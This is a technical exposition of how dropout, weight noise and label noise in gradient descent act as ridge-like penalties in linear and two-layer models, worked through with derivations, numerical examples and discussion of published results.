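The first term contains pXθ because dropout removes a fraction 1 − p of the features on average. To compensate, users either multiply the weights by p after training or divide the kept features by p during training. Writing φ = pθ for the rescaled weights turns the average loss into

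(1/2n)‖y − Xφ‖² + ((1 − p)/2p) Σⱼ (‖xⱼ‖²/n) φⱼ².

Each weight thus has its own coefficient λⱼ, equal to (1 − p)/p times the mean square of its feature. If every feature has mean square 1, every coefficient is (1 − p)/p, which is 0.25 for p = 0.8 and 1 for p = 0.5. The weight on a feature with mean square 100 has a coefficient 100 times larger.

The dropout penalty does not depend on the features' units of measurement. Changing a length from metres to centimetres multiplies the feature's mean square by 10,000 and divides its squared weight by 10,000, so the penalty stays the same, while an ordinary ridge penalty would change. Dropout is therefore equivalent to ridge only after rescaling the features to equal mean square. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) note in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* that this rescaling is standard practice before ridge regression. Hanin and Sun find that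 projecting the inputs onto a random subspace, instead of deleting individual features, spreads the penalty evenly over all weights when the input dimension is large.

Yang and Suzuki (2023), in *Dropout Drops Double Descent*, show the effect on predictions. Unregularised linear regression has a peak in test error when the number of examples is close to the number of features. In simulations with independent standard normal features, dropout with p = 0.8 removed the peak, and the test error fell steadily as examples were added. Such features have nearly equal mean squares, so this is close to ordinary ridge with λ = 0.25. (They proved the steady fall only for an approximation to the test error.)

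In the one-weight example with x = y = 1, dropout either leaves the weight alone or moves it towards 1, so the trained weight converges to 1 with no shrinkage. Rescaling it by p = 0.8 then gives 0.8, the same value as input noise with σ² = 0.25, but without any fluctuation. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024) show in *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model* that whenever the features are uncorrelated, the trained weights equal the least-squares weights and all the shrinkage comes from the rescaling. They warn that rescaling can make the estimate worse, because it introduces a bias that doesn't go away with more data.

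### Logistic regression has no single coefficient

In the analysis of logistic regression by Wager and colleagues, the label enters the loss only through a term that is linear in the inputs. Noise with mean zero doesn't change the average of that term, so it adds a penalty to the expected loss that doesn't depend on the labels. The penalty is never negative because the rest of the loss is convex. For small noise, it is approximately half the variance of the noisy score, multiplied by qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) and averaged over examples, where qᵢ is the predicted probability for example i.

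With Gaussian input noise this gives

(σ²/2)‖θ‖² × average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ).

Bishop's formula for classification reduces to the same expression. The factor that multiplies ‖θ‖²/2 is σ²/4 when every prediction is ½ and about σ²/100 when every prediction is 0.99. Because this factor depends on the weights, the penalty also rewards confident predictions, which can require larger weights, and no fixed λ can capture both this effect and the shrinkage of the weights.

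With dropout, the penalty becomes

((1 − p)/2pn) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) xᵢⱼ²θⱼ².

A feature adds nothing to this sum on examples where it is zero, and little where the prediction is confident. Dropout can therefore leave a large weight on a rare word that strongly indicates a document's topic, whereas ridge penalises that weight as much as any other of the same size. Wager and colleagues describe dropout as ridge applied after dividing each feature by the square root of its estimated Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine that feature's weight.

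A simulation compared dropout with ridge using 75 training examples. Only 50 features carried signal, each active 4% of the time, while another 1,000 were always active. With both methods optimally tuned, dropout was right on 73% of the test examples that had an active useful feature, and ridge on 66%. Over all test examples, dropout was right on 55% and ridge on 53%.

The approximation is accurate for moderate predictions but underestimates the penalty for very confident ones. The exact penalty can also differ considerably from ridge. With a single feature, it never exceeds (1 − p) ln 2 per example, about 0.14 for p = 0.8, however large the weight becomes. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, determine when the penalty stays bounded in linear classification and show that it need not be convex and may fall as a weight moves away from zero. They also construct data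 distributions that suit dropout better than ridge, and others that suit ridge better.

### The mean agrees but the variance does not

The results so far concern the average loss, but Clara and colleagues studied the dropout iterates themselves, for linear regression with full-batch gradients, a constant step size and a new dropout mask at every step. They confirm that the mean iterate follows gradient descent on the average loss and converges exponentially fast to its minimiser, the ridge-type solution. However, the covariance of the iterates converges to that of the ridge-type solution plus an extra term that does not vanish.

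A small example shows where the extra term comes from. There are two features with mean square 1 and correlation 0.5, the targets equal their sum, and p = 0.5. The average loss is lowest when both trained weights are 1.2. If dropout keeps both features at that point, the predictions are too large, and a gradient of size 0.3 pushes each weight down. If it keeps only one, that feature's weight must also account for the correlated feature that was dropped, so a gradient of the same size pushes it up. These pushes cancel on average, but they continue even at the minimum of the average loss.

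The extra variance of a single dropout run over the ridge-type solution is zero when the features are uncorrelated, because no feature can then compensate for a dropped one. Clara and colleagues prove that this extra variance is strictly positive when every feature is correlated with at least one other, XᵀX is invertible, and the step size is small enough. Their upper and lower bounds are both proportional to the step size. They also prove that the ridge-type solution, which can be computed directly, has the smallest covariance among all estimators that are linear in the targets and have the same mean.

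Averaging the iterates reduces the fluctuations with little extra computation. The mean squared distance between the running average and the ridge-type solution falls as 1/k in the number of steps k. The size of the fluctuations also depends on how one implements dropout. Clara and colleagues use the same mask for all examples within a step. Drawing a separate mask for each example would leave the average loss unchanged but make the gradient noise smaller, because each gradient would average over n masks.

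*Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu, 2024) describes the fluctuations in more detail. If the step size η times the largest curvature is below 2, the weights settle into a single distribution that doesn't depend on the starting point. This holds even when XᵀX is not invertible, as long as no feature is zero throughout the data. The typical distance from the ridge-type solution is proportional to √η, and for small η the distribution is approximately Gaussian. In a simulation with 100 examples and five features, the expected squared distance between two runs grew in some directions when the step size was only 2% above the limit.

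Li and colleagues prove similar results for SGD that uses one new example at each step, with somewhat stricter limits on the step size. The running average is again approximately Gaussian around the ridge-type solution, now for the expected loss on new data. They use this to construct confidence intervals for the true weights. But the intervals centre on the ridge-type solution, so with correlated features they will generally miss the true weights once there is enough data.

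### Noise that enters the gradient only once

Clara and colleagues also analyse a simplified dropout, which computes the gradient of the full model and then sets random components of it to zero. Each step updates a random subset of the weights, but the predictions always use every feature. The mask therefore enters the gradient only once, so the expected gradient is p times the ordinary one and the penalty disappears. If XᵀX is invertible and the step size is small enough, the weights converge to the least-squares solution. The variance due to the masks also falls to zero, because the full gradient is zero at that solution and masking it has no effect.

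In the two-feature example, simplified dropout ends with both weights at 1. With standard dropout, the weights have a mean of 1.2. Multiplying by p gives 0.6, the ridge solution for λ = 1. Both methods use the same random masks, and they differ only in that standard dropout also applies them to the predictions.

Minibatch sampling has no penalty for a similar reason. A random batch decides which examples count at this step, but it doesn't alter the prediction error of any example, so the expected gradient is still the full gradient. Dropout removes columns of X, which changes the predictions, while minibatching removes whole rows together with their targets. (Perturbing the weights of a one-layer linear model changes the predictions but not the factor that multiplies the error, so it too leaves the expected gradient unchanged.)

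Hanin and Sun's formula for the average loss covers input noise and minibatches together. The penalty coefficient is σ² for every batch size, and setting σ² to zero leaves the original loss.

### Dropout in larger networks

Even the match in the average loss can disappear in networks with a hidden layer. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) studies networks whose width goes to infinity while the step size and dropout rate change with it. A dropout penalty remains in only two of the possible limits. In one of them, the probability of keeping a unit falls in inverse proportion to the width, so the average number of active units stays bounded, and the step size shrinks faster than the keep probability. Training with dropout then follows the same path as training with an explicit penalty over any fixed length of time. The explicit penalty is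 easier to use because it does not need a vanishing step size.

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, looked for a ridge coefficient in networks trained with dropout to classify handwritten digits. At the end of training they computed the gradient of the loss without dropout and found the λ whose ridge term came closest to cancelling it. The method had recovered known penalties in networks trained with explicit regularisation, at least when the penalties were neither very weak nor very strong. For dropout, the best λ explained only a small part of the gradient. When they retrained the networks from the same initial weights with the fitted ridge penalty in place of dropout, test performance did not match that of the dropout networks.

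The poor fit agrees with the linear theory, since dropout gives each weight its own coefficient even in linear regression. The experiment is therefore evidence against a single ridge coefficient for dropout in these networks, but not against a penalty that weights each unit by its activity.

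## Noise added to the weights of a multi-layer linear model

Noise on the weights leaves the expected gradient of a one-layer linear model unchanged, but it adds an exact ridge penalty when the model has a second layer. As before, training evaluates the gradient at the perturbed weights and then discards the perturbation.

### The penalty for two weights

The smallest two-layer model has weights u and v, output uv and loss ½(w − uv)² for a target w. Add independent perturbations ε₁ to u and ε₂ to v, each with mean zero and variance s². The gradient with respect to u becomes

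−[w − (u + ε₁)(v + ε₂)](v + ε₂).

Like a noisy input in linear regression, the noisy v enters twice. Since (v + ε₂)² averages v² + s², the expected gradient is

−(w − uv)v + s²u.

By symmetry, the gradient for v gains a term s²v. Averaging the loss itself gives the same answer:

E ½[w − (u + ε₁)(v + ε₂)]² = ½(w − uv)² + (s²/2)(u² + v²) + s⁴/2.

The last term does not depend on the weights, so λ = s². This calculation uses no Taylor expansion, so it holds for any noise variance, and the step size does not appear in it.

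The mean path matches the ridge-regularised flow only as η goes to zero, because the gradient here is cubic in the weights. With noisy inputs the gradient was linear, so the mean path followed gradient descent on the ridge loss exactly. For w = 1, s² = 0.04 and η = 0.01, the averaged loss has a minimum at u = v ≈ 0.98, and each weight fluctuates around it with a standard deviation of about 0.017, again proportional to √η.

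### Ridge on the factors, soft thresholding of the product

Many pairs of weights have the same product β = uv. Among them, u² + v² is smallest when |u| = |v|, where it equals 2|β|. Minimising over all the pairs therefore leaves

½(w − β)² + s²|β|.

For positive β the slope is β − w + s², so the minimum is at β = w − s² if w exceeds s². If w lies between −s² and s², the minimum is at zero, and if w is below −s², it is at w + s². This rule, called soft thresholding, shrinks the target's magnitude by a fixed amount, stopping at zero, whereas ridge on a single weight shrinks it by a fixed fraction.

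| Target w | Product uv with weight noise, s² = 0.25 | Single weight with ridge, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 9.75 | 8 |

The same calculation works for a diagonal linear network, which is linear regression with each coefficient written as a product, βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ. Independent noise on all the weights gives uⱼ and vⱼ a ridge coefficient of s² times the mean square of feature j. Minimising over the factors then yields the lasso, linear regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients.

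Orvieto, Raj and colleagues, in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, derive the lasso from a slightly different network, with βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ². For features with mean square 1, λ is then 4s² and the threshold is 2s², twice as large as for the product. The coefficient thus depends on how one writes the model, even when both versions can represent the same predictions. (They don't recommend noisy training as a way to solve the lasso, for which there are faster algorithms.)

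Whether thresholding improves predictions depends on the target. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) finds that in diagonal linear networks, the sum of absolute coefficients is a good guide to performance on new data when the true coefficients are sparse, but the largest absolute coefficient is a better guide when they are dense.

### How fast the weights balance

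Under the ridge-regularised flow, du/dt = (w − uv)v − s²u, and the equation for v has the same form. Multiplying the first by 2u and the second by 2v gives the rates of change of u² and v². The loss contributes 2(w − uv)uv to both, so it cancels from their difference:

d(u² − v²)/dt = −2s²(u² − v²).

Gradient flow leaves the imbalance unchanged unless there is noise, which makes it decay as e^(−2s²t). For s² = 0.04 and η = 0.01, the imbalance halves about every 870 steps, while near the solution for w = 1 the error in the product falls by a factor of e in 50 steps or fewer. A run therefore fits the target long before it balances its weights.

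The imbalance u² − v² is easy to average over runs. At any u and v, its expected change over a noisy step is −2ηs² times its current value, plus terms of order η². Because the leading term is linear in the imbalance, the average imbalance over many runs follows the flow's decay law when η is small, even though the weights follow a non-linear equation.

### Three or more factors

*Training Diagonal Linear Networks with Stochastic Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2025) extends this analysis to diagonal networks of any depth. Sharpness-aware minimisation normally evaluates the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is especially high. The stochastic version uses random Gaussian perturbations instead, which are the weight noise considered here. For the worst-case version, *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022)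 proves that, on a certain class of problems with diagonal networks, it always reaches a solution that generalises better than the one from gradient descent.

They assume exact linear labels and whitened inputs, meaning features that are uncorrelated and have mean square 1. The averaged loss then splits into a separate problem for each coefficient. (Their loss has no factor of ½, so their penalty s²‖θ‖² for two layers corresponds to λ = s², and their time runs twice as fast as ours. The results below use our convention.)

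For three weights u, v and z with output uvz, the penalty is

½[s²(u²v² + u²z² + v²z²) + s⁴(u² + v² + z²) + s⁶].

The plain L2 part now has a coefficient of only s⁴. The other terms contain products of weights, so the penalty pulls u towards zero with strength u[s²(v² + z²) + s⁴]. With s² = 0.04, the factor in brackets is 0.082 when v and z equal 1 and 0.0024 when they equal 0.1. Because the factor falls as the weights shrink, a fixed λ cannot reproduce this penalty.

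Clara and colleagues show that all stationary points of the averaged loss are balanced, meaning that the weights for a given coefficient have the same magnitude in every layer. Among factorisations of the same product, all and only the balanced ones minimise the Hessian trace. They also minimise the average sharpness, the mean increase in loss caused by the perturbations.

With more than two layers, the stationary points still shrink large targets and set small ones to zero, but no longer by soft thresholding. For three layers, a non-zero stationary point exists only if |w| is at least about 3.08s³. With s² = 0.04, this threshold is 0.025, compared with 0.04 for two layers, but a target of 1 shrinks more, to 0.92 instead of 0.96. In very deep networks, the threshold is close to ½(2s)ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. As L grows, it tends to zero if s is below ½ and grows without limit if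 s is above ½.

Depth also makes the starting point matter more. With two weights and w above s², zero is a saddle point, and gradient flow from almost any nearby start moves away from it. With three or more weights, the penalty terms outweigh the target term near zero, so zero is a local minimum of the averaged loss however large w is. Gradient flow that starts close enough to zero then converges to it instead of fitting the target.

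### What the theorems cover on the noisy path

For gradient flow on the averaged loss, Clara and colleagues prove that the imbalance between adjacent layers decays at least as fast as e^(−2rt), with r = s^(2L−2). The actual decay can be much faster. For three weights u, v and z, the imbalance u² − v² decays at a rate of 2s²(z² + s²), which equals the guaranteed rate of 2s⁴ only if z is zero. With s² = 0.04 and z = 1, it is 26 times the guaranteed rate.

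They prove a similar result for ordinary gradient descent on the averaged loss, with a guaranteed rate one quarter of the flow's. The step size must stay below a limit that depends on the noise and the initial loss. If the step size shrinks as 1/k, where k is the number of steps, the guaranteed decay slows from exponential to a power of k.

These balancing results concern a path without noise. For the noisy path, Clara and colleagues analyse a modified algorithm that pulls the weights back into a large ball whenever they leave it. If the step sizes have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum, every limit point of the path is a stationary point of the averaged loss, and the averaged loss converges along the path. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence, and it does not rule out saddle points or the stationary point at zero. The ball must be large when the noise is weak.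 For s = 0.2, its radius must be at least 3.5 times the norm of the true coefficients with two layers and 22 times with three.

The analysis leaves constant step sizes as an open problem. In simulations with two weights and a target of about 3.14, noisy runs moved slowly towards balance, though not at every step, and then hovered around a global minimum of the averaged loss. This result agrees with the small-step calculation above, but the simulations covered only one target.

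### Full weight matrices

In an ordinary two-layer linear network, a matrix W₁ maps d₀ inputs to d₁ hidden units and W₂ maps those to d₂ outputs. Noise in W₂ disturbs each of the d₂ outputs, with a variance proportional to the squared size of the hidden activations. Noise in W₁ disturbs each hidden unit by an amount that grows with the number of inputs, and W₂ passes the disturbance on. With whitened inputs, the average loss gains

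(s²/2)(d₂‖W₁‖² + d₀‖W₂‖²) + ½s⁴d₀d₁d₂.

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first layer has λ = d₂s² and the second λ = d₀s², so a single ridge coefficient is correct only if the network has as many outputs as inputs. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the coefficients are 10s² and 100s². (For inputs that are not whitened, the penalty on W₁ applies to the squared hidden activations instead of the squared weights.)

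If the hidden layer is wide enough, we can again minimise over all factorisations of the product M = W₂W₁. Orvieto and colleagues obtain a penalty on the sum of the singular values of M, which are the factors by which M stretches its principal directions. For whitened inputs, the coefficient is s²√(d₀d₂), so each singular value is soft-thresholded by that amount, about 32s² in the example. At the minimum, d₂‖W₁‖² equals d₀‖W₂‖², so in the example the squared norm of the second layer is a tenth of that of the first.

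The hidden width d₁ appears only in the s⁴ term, whose gradient is zero. The width still affects training because the s⁴ term comes from random errors in the perturbed predictions, and these errors make individual gradients noisier. Orvieto and colleagues avoid this problem by perturbing one randomly chosen layer at a time with variance 2s². This leaves the expected penalty unchanged and removes the product of the two perturbations that causes the s⁴ term.

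In a linear network with 10 inputs and one output, trained on 40 examples, both methods minimised the regularised loss when there were 50 hidden units. With 300 hidden units and the same step size of 0.1, only layer-by-layer noise came close to the minimum. So training can be too noisy to get close to the minimum even when the coefficient in the expected gradient is correct.

Layer-by-layer noise also helped in non-linear networks. On CIFAR-10 image classification, it raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 by 0.3 percentage points over a baseline of about 94.4%. Noise in all layers at once reduced accuracy when its standard deviation exceeded 0.1. Each result averages three runs. These experiments compared noisy training with ordinary training, not with an explicit ridge penalty, so they are evidence of regularisation but not of a particular λ. *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms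 through Entropy Flow Computations* (2025) proves a bound on the generalisation error of SGD with this kind of noise, but only for strongly convex losses, which excludes losses that depend on products of weights.

### When the step size and the noise both shrink

The limit of small steps and weak noise depends on how long training lasts. If η goes to zero while s stays fixed, each run of the two-weight model follows the ridge-regularised flow, and for w above s² the product of the weights ends at w − s². If instead s goes to zero while η and the number of steps stay fixed, only plain gradient descent remains, and the imbalance hardly changes.

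Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, let the step size η and the noise variance s² go to zero while the number of steps grows as 1/(ηs²). The weights first approach the set where the loss is zero, which takes on the order of 1/η steps, then drift along this set towards smaller values of half the Hessian trace. For Gaussian weight noise, the same limit holds whether the step size or the noise variance shrinks faster.

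In the two-weight model, half the Hessian trace is ½(u² + v²) on the zero-loss curve uv = w. After k steps the imbalance has been multiplied by e^(−2ηs²k), the same rate as in the ridge-regularised flow, but the product stays at w because the threshold s² has gone to zero. Weak noise therefore leads to the pair of weights that fits the target with the smallest L2 norm. The theorem assumes that the zero-loss set is smooth, which rules out w = 0, where the set consists of two crossing lines.

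The penalty depends on the form of the noise as well as its strength. Shalova and colleagues also study DropConnect, which multiplies each weight by a random factor 1 + ε. If ε has variance s², the noisy product has mean uv and variance (2s² + s⁴)u²v². The resulting penalty is ridge on uv with λ = 2s² + s⁴. It is the same for balanced and unbalanced weights with the same product, so the drift along the zero-loss curve disappears.

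### Noise that stays in the weights

Many noisy training methods add noise to the update and leave it in the weights. In stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, for example, each step evaluates the gradient at the current weights and then adds Gaussian noise. The expected gradient contains no penalty, and the noise accumulates. The weight noise described so far does not accumulate. If we track the perturbed weights, each step subtracts the previous perturbation and adds a new one.

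Shalova and colleagues find that Langevin noise acts more slowly than weight noise, taking on the order of 1/(η²σ²) steps, where σ² is the variance of the noise added to the gradient. With η = 0.1 and both noise variances equal to 0.01, that is 10,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for weight noise. Label noise is equally slow, and *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) derives a balancing rate proportional to η² for it in the two-weight model. In the limit, Langevin noise makes the weights move randomly along the zero-loss set rather than drift steadily towards one point.

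In the two-weight model, adding independent noise of equal variance to u and v raises u² and v² by the same amount on average. For small steps, the mean of the imbalance u² − v² therefore stays at its initial value, while its mean square keeps growing. On the zero-loss curve, the squared norm u² + v² equals the square root of (u² − v²)² + 4w². This is a convex function of the imbalance, so its average over runs rises as the imbalance varies more between runs. Noise that stays in the weights therefore increases their squared norm on average, whereas a ridge penalty would reduce it.

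## Label noise in a model with two weights

Label noise stays in the weights, as Langevin noise does, but in the two-weight model it acts like a ridge penalty with λ = ησ²/2. Langevin noise perturbs u and v independently, whereas label noise perturbs the target, and the error reaches each weight multiplied by the other. The smaller weight therefore receives larger perturbations, so its square grows faster on average and the two weights become closer in size.

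Let the model output uv and let y > 0 be the target. (We called the target w above, but here w will stand for a weight.) Each step draws a fresh ε with mean zero and variance σ², then follows the gradient of ½(uv − y − ε)². With r = uv − y − ε for the noisy residual, the update is

u → u − ηrv,  v → v − ηru.

### The coefficient from the imbalance

Square both updates and subtract. The terms containing ηruv cancel, which leaves

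u² − v² → (1 − η²r²)(u² − v²).

This is exact for any step size and any noise. Weight decay multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, and so multiplies the imbalance by (1 − ηλ)², or about 1 − 2ηλ. Once uv is close to y, the residual r is mostly −ε and r² averages about σ². The two rates are equal when 2ηλ = η²σ², which gives

λ = ησ²/2.

With label noise, the squared noise appears only in the square of the update, so it has an extra factor of η. When the inputs or weights are noisy instead, the squared noise appears in the gradient itself, and λ does not depend on the step size. If each step averages B examples with independent label noise, σ² becomes σ²/B.

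If y = 1, η = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, then λ = 0.0125 and the imbalance shrinks by 0.25% per step on average, so it halves in about 277 steps. This also holds for single runs, because with Gaussian noise the imbalance after 277 steps typically varies by only about 6% between runs.

Even this variation disappears in stochastic gradient flow, because the noise moves the weights along (v, u), which is at right angles to (u, −v), the direction in which u² − v² changes fastest. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) use this in *Stochastic Collapse* to show that the imbalance decays exactly as e^(−ησ²t) in every run.

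The argument doesn't depend on the squared loss. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a similar law for any loss that stays the same when one weight is multiplied by a positive factor and the other is divided by it. For two scalar weights, the variance of the loss's derivative with respect to uv replaces σ². Explicit weight decay adds to the coefficient from the noise, so the imbalance behaves as if the weight decay were the sum of the two.

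### Equal weights follow the ridge flow, plus noise

The imbalance tells us how the weights divide the product between them, but not whether the product itself shrinks. For that, set u = v = w. Each step now multiplies w by 1 − ηr, and stochastic gradient flow is

dw = w(y − w²) dt + η^½σw dW.

Ridge-regularised gradient flow has no random term and an extra −λw. The comparison is easiest for log w. Itô's rule, the chain rule for random paths, adds half the second derivative of the function times the variance of the kicks. The second derivative of log w is −1/w² and the variance of the kicks is ησ²w² dt, so the extra term is −ησ²/2 and

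d log w = (y − w² − ησ²/2) dt + η^½σ dW.

Under the ridge-regularised flow, log w changes at the rate y − w² − λ. The two drifts are identical if λ = ησ²/2, the same value obtained from the imbalance. The penalty comes from the multiplicative noise, as in the earlier example of a weight multiplied by 1.1 or 0.9 at each step.

Chen and colleagues solve this equation exactly. In our notation,

w(t)² = e^(A(t)) / [w(0)⁻² + 2∫₀ᵗ e^(A(τ)) dτ],  A(t) = 2(y − λ)t + 2η^½σW(t).

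Deleting the random term from A(t) gives the exact solution of the ridge-regularised flow. A single noisy run therefore follows the same formula as that flow, except that the exponent fluctuates randomly.

Where does the output settle? In the stationary distribution the average of log w no longer changes, so its average drift must be zero. This gives

E w² = y − ησ²/2,

provided that the right-hand side is positive. The ridge-regularised flow ends at w² = y − λ, so the average output matches, and the noise soft-thresholds the target as weight noise does. In the example, the average output is 0.9875.

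In a single run, the stationary output has a gamma distribution with variance 2λ(y − λ), so its standard deviation in the example is 0.157, more than twelve times the shrinkage of 0.0125. We would have to average the output over roughly 1,500 steps to reduce the sampling error to the size of the shrinkage. The expected loss against the clean target is about 0.0124, roughly 160 times the loss at the ridge solution.

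### The averages that do not match

The drift of log w matches the ridge flow, but the average of log w over runs does not follow the ridge path, because the drift contains w², which is not a linear function of log w. Other averages depart from the ridge path in other ways. The table gives the λ implied by each average, first while small weights are growing and then after training has settled. The settled values hold to first order in η.

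| Average over runs | λ during early growth | λ after settling |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the weight, log w | ησ²/2 | ησ² |
| Weight, w | 0 | 3ησ²/4 |
| Output, w² | −ησ²/2 | ησ²/2 |

When w is small, the w² in the drift is negligible. The noise has mean zero, so the mean weight grows at rate y, as it would without noise, whereas the ridge flow predicts y − λ. The mean output grows faster, at rate 2y + ησ², because squaring gives more weight to runs in which the noise has made w larger. Estimating the ridge coefficient from the mean output at this stage would therefore give a negative value.

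After settling, all three coefficients are higher. The squared mean weight equals the mean of w² minus the variance of w, which is about ησ²/4, so it settles at

(E w)² ≈ y − ησ²/2 − ησ²/4 = y − 3ησ²/4.

In the example, this is 0.981 instead of 0.9875. The logarithm emphasises runs with small weights even more, so its coefficient is larger still.

None of these averages has the same coefficient in both columns, so none follows a single ridge path from a small initialisation to the end of training. In stochastic gradient flow, however, the imbalance decays with the same coefficient, λ = ησ²/2, throughout training, whatever the value of uv.

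### When the noise exceeds the signal

If y is less than ησ²/2, the drift of log w is negative at every w. The weight then tends to zero and the model learns nothing, as under ridge-regularised flow with λ > y. For example, if y = 1, η = 0.1 and σ = 5, then λ = ησ²/2 = 1.25, which exceeds y. Gradient flow without noise or a penalty would move the weight away from zero.

If ε takes only the values 5 and −5, each step near zero multiplies the weight by either 1.6 or 0.6. One step of each kind multiplies it by 0.96, so in a typical run the weight shrinks by about 2% per step. The average factor is 1.1, however, so the mean weight across runs at first grows by 10% per step, driven by a few runs that draw the larger factor unusually often. The w² term eventually stops the growth in those runs, and their weights collapse toward zero too. For this two-valued noise, the exact threshold for collapse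 is σ ≈ 4.58, close to the 4.47 that the continuous equation gives.

The weights can collapse to zero even when they are unequal. Each update multiplies the sum u + v by 1 − ηr and the difference u − v by 1 + ηr. Near zero, r is about −y − ε, so the logarithm of the sum drifts at rate y − λ and the logarithm of the difference at rate −y − λ. The difference always shrinks, so whether the model learns depends on the sum. If v = −u, the sum stays at zero, and the model cannot learn a positive target at any noise level.

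Chen and colleagues prove a corresponding condition for a single neuron that outputs v times a smooth function of ux, where the function is zero at the origin. The weights are attracted to zero if ησ²/2 times the function's slope at the origin exceeds |Σxᵢyᵢ|/Σxᵢ². With one input x = 1 and a linear function, this reduces to the threshold above. Chen and colleagues simulated the neuron 1,000 times at each noise level, and the share of runs that ended near zero rose abruptly around the predicted noise level. Ziyin and colleagues find that the coefficient of explicit weight decay again adds to ησ²/2, so weight decay lowers the noise needed for collapse.

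A smaller step size can gradually reverse the collapse. Suppose the weight has fallen to 10⁻⁶ under σ = 5 and η = 0.1, and η then drops to 0.01. Now λ is 0.125, so log w rises by 0.00875 per step on average, and a typical run needs about 1,600 steps to get back to a weight near 1. Recovery takes longer if training spends more steps at the larger step size.

### Training time and the starting imbalance

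Even noise-free gradient descent reduces the imbalance slightly, since the factor 1 − η²r² is below 1 while the model is still fitting the target. Starting from u = 2 and v = 0, with y = 1 and η = 0.1, the imbalance falls from 4 to 3.94 within a few steps, then stops changing because the residual has vanished. Label noise keeps the residual away from zero, so the imbalance continues to fall.

The number of steps needed to reduce the imbalance is proportional to 1/(η²σ²). Near the balanced solution in the example, the fitting error falls by a factor of e in about 5 steps and the imbalance in about 400. Reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the half-life of the imbalance from 277 steps to 27,700. In training time t = ηk, where k is the number of steps, the half-life rises from 28 to 277. So if η goes to zero at a fixed training time, the balancing disappears and we recover ordinary gradient flow.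 To keep the balancing, the number of steps must grow as 1/η².

The effect on the product, by contrast, depends on the current step size and not on the length of training. If η decays slowly to zero after the weights have balanced, λ also goes to zero and uv returns to y. The weights stay balanced, so the run ends at the solution with the smallest L2 norm among those that fit the target. Ridge-regularised flow with a fixed λ would keep the shrinkage.

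At practical step sizes the coefficient is somewhat larger than ησ²/2. The residual contains the fresh noise ε and also the error that earlier noise has left in the output. Near the balanced solution this error, e = uv − y, follows

e → (1 − 2ηy)e + 2ηyε,

and its variance settles at ηyσ²/(1 − ηy). Adding the fresh noise gives an average r² of σ²/(1 − ηy). For y = 1, *The Map Behind the Flow* derives the resulting balancing rate,

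η²σ²/(1 − η) per step,

to leading order in the noise variance. The finite-step coefficient is then ησ²/[2(1 − η)]. In the example it is 0.0139 instead of 0.0125, and the half-life is 250 steps instead of 277. Stochastic gradient flow misses this factor because it ignores corrections that grow with η.

The same factor applies to the shrinkage of the output. In the stationary distribution, the average of log|1 − ηr| must be zero. For weak noise, the average residual is therefore −η/2 times the average of r², which gives a mean output of about 0.9861. The imbalance and the output still give the same λ, but it is about 11% higher than in the continuous equation.

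Before the weights balance, the factor is 1/[1 − η(u² + v²)/2], which is larger than at balance because uneven weights make the loss more sharply curved. In a run that starts at u = 2 and v = 0, the half-life of the imbalance is about 215 steps soon after the model has fit the target, and it lengthens to 250 as the weights even out. A run that starts too far from balance won't reach this stage, because the fitted solution is unstable once η(u² + v²) exceeds 2.

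Simulations in *The Map Behind the Flow*, with σ between 0.01 and 0.08, closely follow the predicted rate for η below 1. The formula diverges at η = 1, where the balanced solution becomes unstable, but the actual rate stays finite. An approximate analysis predicts a balancing rate of 0.676σ per step at η = 1, and the rate measured in the simulation with the weakest noise was within about 1% of this. Converting the predicted rate to a penalty gives λ ≈ 0.34σ, so doubling σ doubles the coefficient instead of quadrupling it. At slightly larger step sizes, gradient descent oscillates and balances the weights even without noise, so we can no longer attribute the coefficient to the noise alone.

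Strong noise can also make individual steps increase the size of the imbalance, because a step reduces it only if η|r| is below √2. In the example with σ = 0.5, exceeding this limit would take a Gaussian draw of about 28 standard deviations. With σ = 5 it takes fewer than three, so some steps will exceed it, although the imbalance still shrinks in the long run.

### The modified loss

Two general theories of SGD predict the same coefficient. The first is the modified loss of Smith and colleagues,

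L + (η/4) E‖∇ℓ‖²,

where ℓ is the loss on one minibatch. Barrett and Dherin had derived the full-batch version, L + (η/4)‖∇L‖². The correction there comes from the finite steps alone. With minibatches, the average squared gradient also includes the variance of the gradient noise.

For the two-weight model, the gradient on one noisy target is r times (v, u), so its squared norm is r²(u² + v²). Averaging over ε gives the modified loss, up to a constant:

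½(uv − y)² + (η/4)(uv − y)²(u² + v²) + (ησ²/4)(u² + v²).

The last term is a ridge penalty with λ = ησ²/2. The middle term is Barrett and Dherin's correction, which vanishes when the model fits the target. Because the theory is accurate only to first order in η, it does not reproduce the finite-step factor. In the example, the modified loss has its minimum at an output of 0.9886. The simulated rule gives 0.9861, which is closer to the simple estimate of 0.9875.

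The theorem by Smith and colleagues covers the mean weights under shuffling, but label noise with fresh draws is a different process. A dataset with two targets, 1.5 and 0.5, shows the difference. With η = 0.1 and a small starting w, a step on the first target multiplies w by 1.15 and a step on the second multiplies it by 1.05. If each target appears once, in either order, w grows by a factor of 1.2075 over two steps. If each step draws a target at random, the mean of w grows by a factor of 1.1² = 1.21, the same as without noise.

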